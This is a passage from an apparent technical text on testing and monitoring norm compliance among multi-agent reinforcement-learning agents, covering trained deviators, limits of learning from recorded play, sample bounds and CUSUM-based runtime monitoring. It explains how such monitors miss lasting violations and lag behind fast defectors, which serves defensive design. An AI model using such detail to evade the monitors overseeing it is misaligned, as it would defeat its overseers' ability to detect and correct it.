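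If a directed search finds no failures, the tester cannot use its episodes in the 3/n formula to bound the failure rate in ordinary use, because the search did not sample ordinary starting states.

### Training an agent to break the norm

Failure counts don't show whether an agent would gain by breaking the norm. When a game is too large to check this exactly, the analyst can train one agent to exploit the others while keeping their policies fixed, as suggested earlier for COOPER.

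Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of a best response as the maximum over all the policies the agent could use. The trained deviator has one of those policies, so its average payoff is a lower bound on that maximum. Consider the pond at γ = 0.7, where turn-taking is unstable, with the agent starting at level 2 on its own turn:

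| Plan | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Take turns as the norm requires | 1.29 |
| Harvest on own turn, then again on the partner's next turn | 1.47 |
| Harvest in the first two steps | 1.70 |

If training settles on the second plan, the analyst learns that deviating gains at least 0.18, which shows that the norm is unstable, though the best deviation gains 0.41. The analyst sees no gain if training finds nothing better than taking turns, even though the norm is still unstable.

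If training an agent to find a profitable deviation turns up nothing, that does not prove that none exists. The training may have been too short, or the deviation may be hard to discover by trial and error. If a deviation increases the agent's reward only after ten specific actions in a row, and the agent has four actions to choose from at each step, random exploration finds that sequence about once in a million attempts.

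An analyst can at least check whether the search is strong enough to find a deviation known to increase reward, for example by adding a reward for some forbidden action and running the same training again. If the new agent does not learn to take the action, the earlier search's failure to find a beneficial deviation is very weak evidence that none exists. The analyst should also measure the most successful deviator again on fresh episodes, because the best of twenty trained agents may have scored high by luck.

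### What recorded play leaves out

Sometimes the analyst has only records of past play, for example from another company's agents. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, proved that even unlimited records of equilibrium play may not be enough to learn an equilibrium. Their example has two players and three states, and whatever one player wins, the other loses:

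- Play begins in state 1, where player 2 alone decides whether to go to state 2 or state 3.
- In state 2, neither player wins anything.
- In state 3, they play a version of matching pennies, a game in which each player picks heads or tails. It favours player 1, provided that player 1 plays it well.

In equilibrium, player 2 always goes to state 2, so the records contain no play from state 3. Suppose that in state 3 each player picks heads or tails, and player 1 wins 3 if the picks match and loses 1 if they differ. If player 1 picks by a fair coin toss, it wins 1 on average, so player 2 is right to stay away. If player 1 always picks heads, player 2 can enter state 3, pick tails and win 1. Both strategies produce the same records as long as player 2 stays away, but only the coin toss is part of an equilibrium.

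Freihaut and colleagues show that for every method that learns only from records, there is a game like this in which the players could gain at least (H − 1)/60 in total, on average, by deviating from what the method learned, where H is the number of steps. More data does not reduce this figure. The theorem is about learning an equilibrium, but the example implies that nobody can certify one from these records either, because any test would have the same result for both versions.

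If the important states appear in the records, but only rarely, the analyst needs at least on the order of C/ε² records. Here ε is the largest gain from deviating that the analyst will accept, and C measures how much more often a state can occur after a deviation than in the records. With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is about ten million records.

This is a serious problem for norms that depend on sanctions, because the more agents comply, the less evidence the records contain about whether violations would be punished. If all agents avoid the forbidden berry, the records contain no examples of how the others would treat an agent that ate it.

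The remedy is to observe the agents in the missing states. Freihaut and colleagues propose an algorithm that trains one player to reach each state while the other follows its equilibrium policy, then records what that policy does there. They tested it on a 3-by-3 grid where two players race to a goal. Policies copied from recorded play did not become less exploitable with more data, while those learned with the new algorithm steadily did. An analyst who has the trained networks can similarly add an agent that breaks the norm and watch how the others respond. If the networks have memory, the violation should occur during play, so that the memory contains a realistic history.

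### What guarantees for approximate equilibria assume

An unsuccessful search for deviations would be much stronger evidence if the learning algorithm were guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy. Such algorithms exist. Once the other agents are frozen, the problem involves a single learner, and Chen and colleagues give the number of samples needed as roughly

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and ε the allowed distance from the best payoff. Constants and logarithmic factors are left out. For the pond at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is about a million samples. If an algorithm with this guarantee found no gain, the analyst could conclude with high probability that no deviation gains much more than 0.1.

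The guarantee requires a finite list of states and a simulator that the analyst can start from any state with any action. Agents that take images as input do not meet these requirements. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible values.

Learning an equilibrium for all the agents at once is harder. Chen and colleagues consider games with a fixed number of steps, where every policy depends only on the current state and the step number. The simplest method estimates the whole game from samples and then solves it. The number of samples it needs grows with the product of the agents' action counts, which is about a million for ten agents with four actions each. With a more sophisticated method, the number of samples grows with the sum instead, which is 40 in the same example.

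The less demanding method finds a Nash equilibrium only in games where two players have opposite interests. In other games, it finds only a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is weaker than the correlated equilibria described earlier, because an agent might gain by disobeying a particular instruction after hearing it, though not by deciding beforehand to ignore the signal. The result may not be cooperative either, since "always harvest" is also an equilibrium of the pond at γ = 0.9.

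Extra structure can make large groups manageable. Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, study one coordinator and many identical local agents. The coordinator sees only k of the local agents at a time. The remaining gain from deviating shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it requires seeing about four times as many agents.

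However, all the agents share one reward, so the result does not apply to an agent that profits at the group's expense. It also compares each policy only with others that use the same limited information. The local agents cannot affect one another's states or the coordinator's, so the result does not cover cases such as agents depleting a shared stock of fish.

### Monitoring after release

Tests before release cannot cover every partner and situation, and agents may continue to learn after release. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) describes a system that monitors a network of agents while they run. The system keeps a tamper-evident log, detects changes in behaviour, estimates which agents caused them, and intervenes.

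The detector follows a statistic Z, such as inequality between the agents' rewards. It adds up how far Z exceeds its normal average μ, after subtracting a small allowance δ for noise:

new total = max(0, old total + Z − μ − δ).

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test adds up how far a monitored statistic Z exceeds its normal average plus an allowance, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Suppose Z normally averages 0.10, the allowance is 0.05 and the threshold is 2. If Z rises to 0.35, the total grows by 0.20 per step and triggers an alarm after about ten steps. A single high reading has little effect on the total, so the test responds mainly to lasting changes.

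To find the agents responsible for a violation, the system tests which logged events help predict later ones and links them into chains. An agent's share of the blame depends on how many chains lead from its actions to the violation, with shorter chains counting more. The system can then reduce the agent's reward, add a small network that blocks forbidden actions, or restrict its communication.

Alqithami ran 87,480 simulations of two games, with 10, 50 or 100 agents in the main experiments. A violation meant asking for too much of a shared resource in one game and contributing too little to a common pot in the other. In some runs, up to 10% of the agents turned hostile at step 200. The median detection delay was 71 steps. With 10% hostile agents, the top suspect was hostile in 97% of the cases where the system produced a ranking.

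The full system reduced violations in 96% of the settings compared with ordinary learning agents, but the median reduction was only 11.9%. In the resource game without hostile agents, the violation rate fell from 52% to 41% with 10 agents and from 71% to 63% with 100. With 500 agents, the relative reduction was 1.5%. A fixed rule that capped excessive requests eliminated violations and gave a higher total reward, so monitoring is the weaker safeguard when a designer can block the forbidden action.

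The blocking network accounted for essentially all of the improvement. Penalties alone did about as well as no intervention, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that local penalties are sufficient. The paper's theoretical limit on the long-run share of violations is also weaker than it sounds. The limit is αH / (λH − g), where α is the target alarm rate, H the length of a penalty period, λ the penalty per step and g the most a hostile agent can gain. With the design's values of α = 0.05 and H = 25, the numerator is 1.25, so λH must exceed g by more than 1.25 to give a useful limit, one below 100%.

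The detector adjusts its threshold to keep alarms at the target rate. This limits false alarms, but if violations became permanent, the threshold would gradually rise until alarms were no more frequent than in a healthy system. An operator should therefore track the violation rate as well as the alarms.

Designers must also declare in advance what counts as a violation, so the system does not discover norms. For a learned norm, the rule extracted before release can supply this definition, and the monitor can then test the assumptions behind the earlier proof. In the lake with ten agents, where the norm tolerates two defectors, a third would reduce the stock by one fish per step. The stock would lose 71 fish during a delay of 71 steps, which may leave time to revise the norm or remove an agent. In the pond, a single defector could empty the stock long before the alarm. There, the monitor is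 useful only alongside a supervisor that blocks forbidden harvests, because the monitor can then count attempts without waiting for one to succeed.
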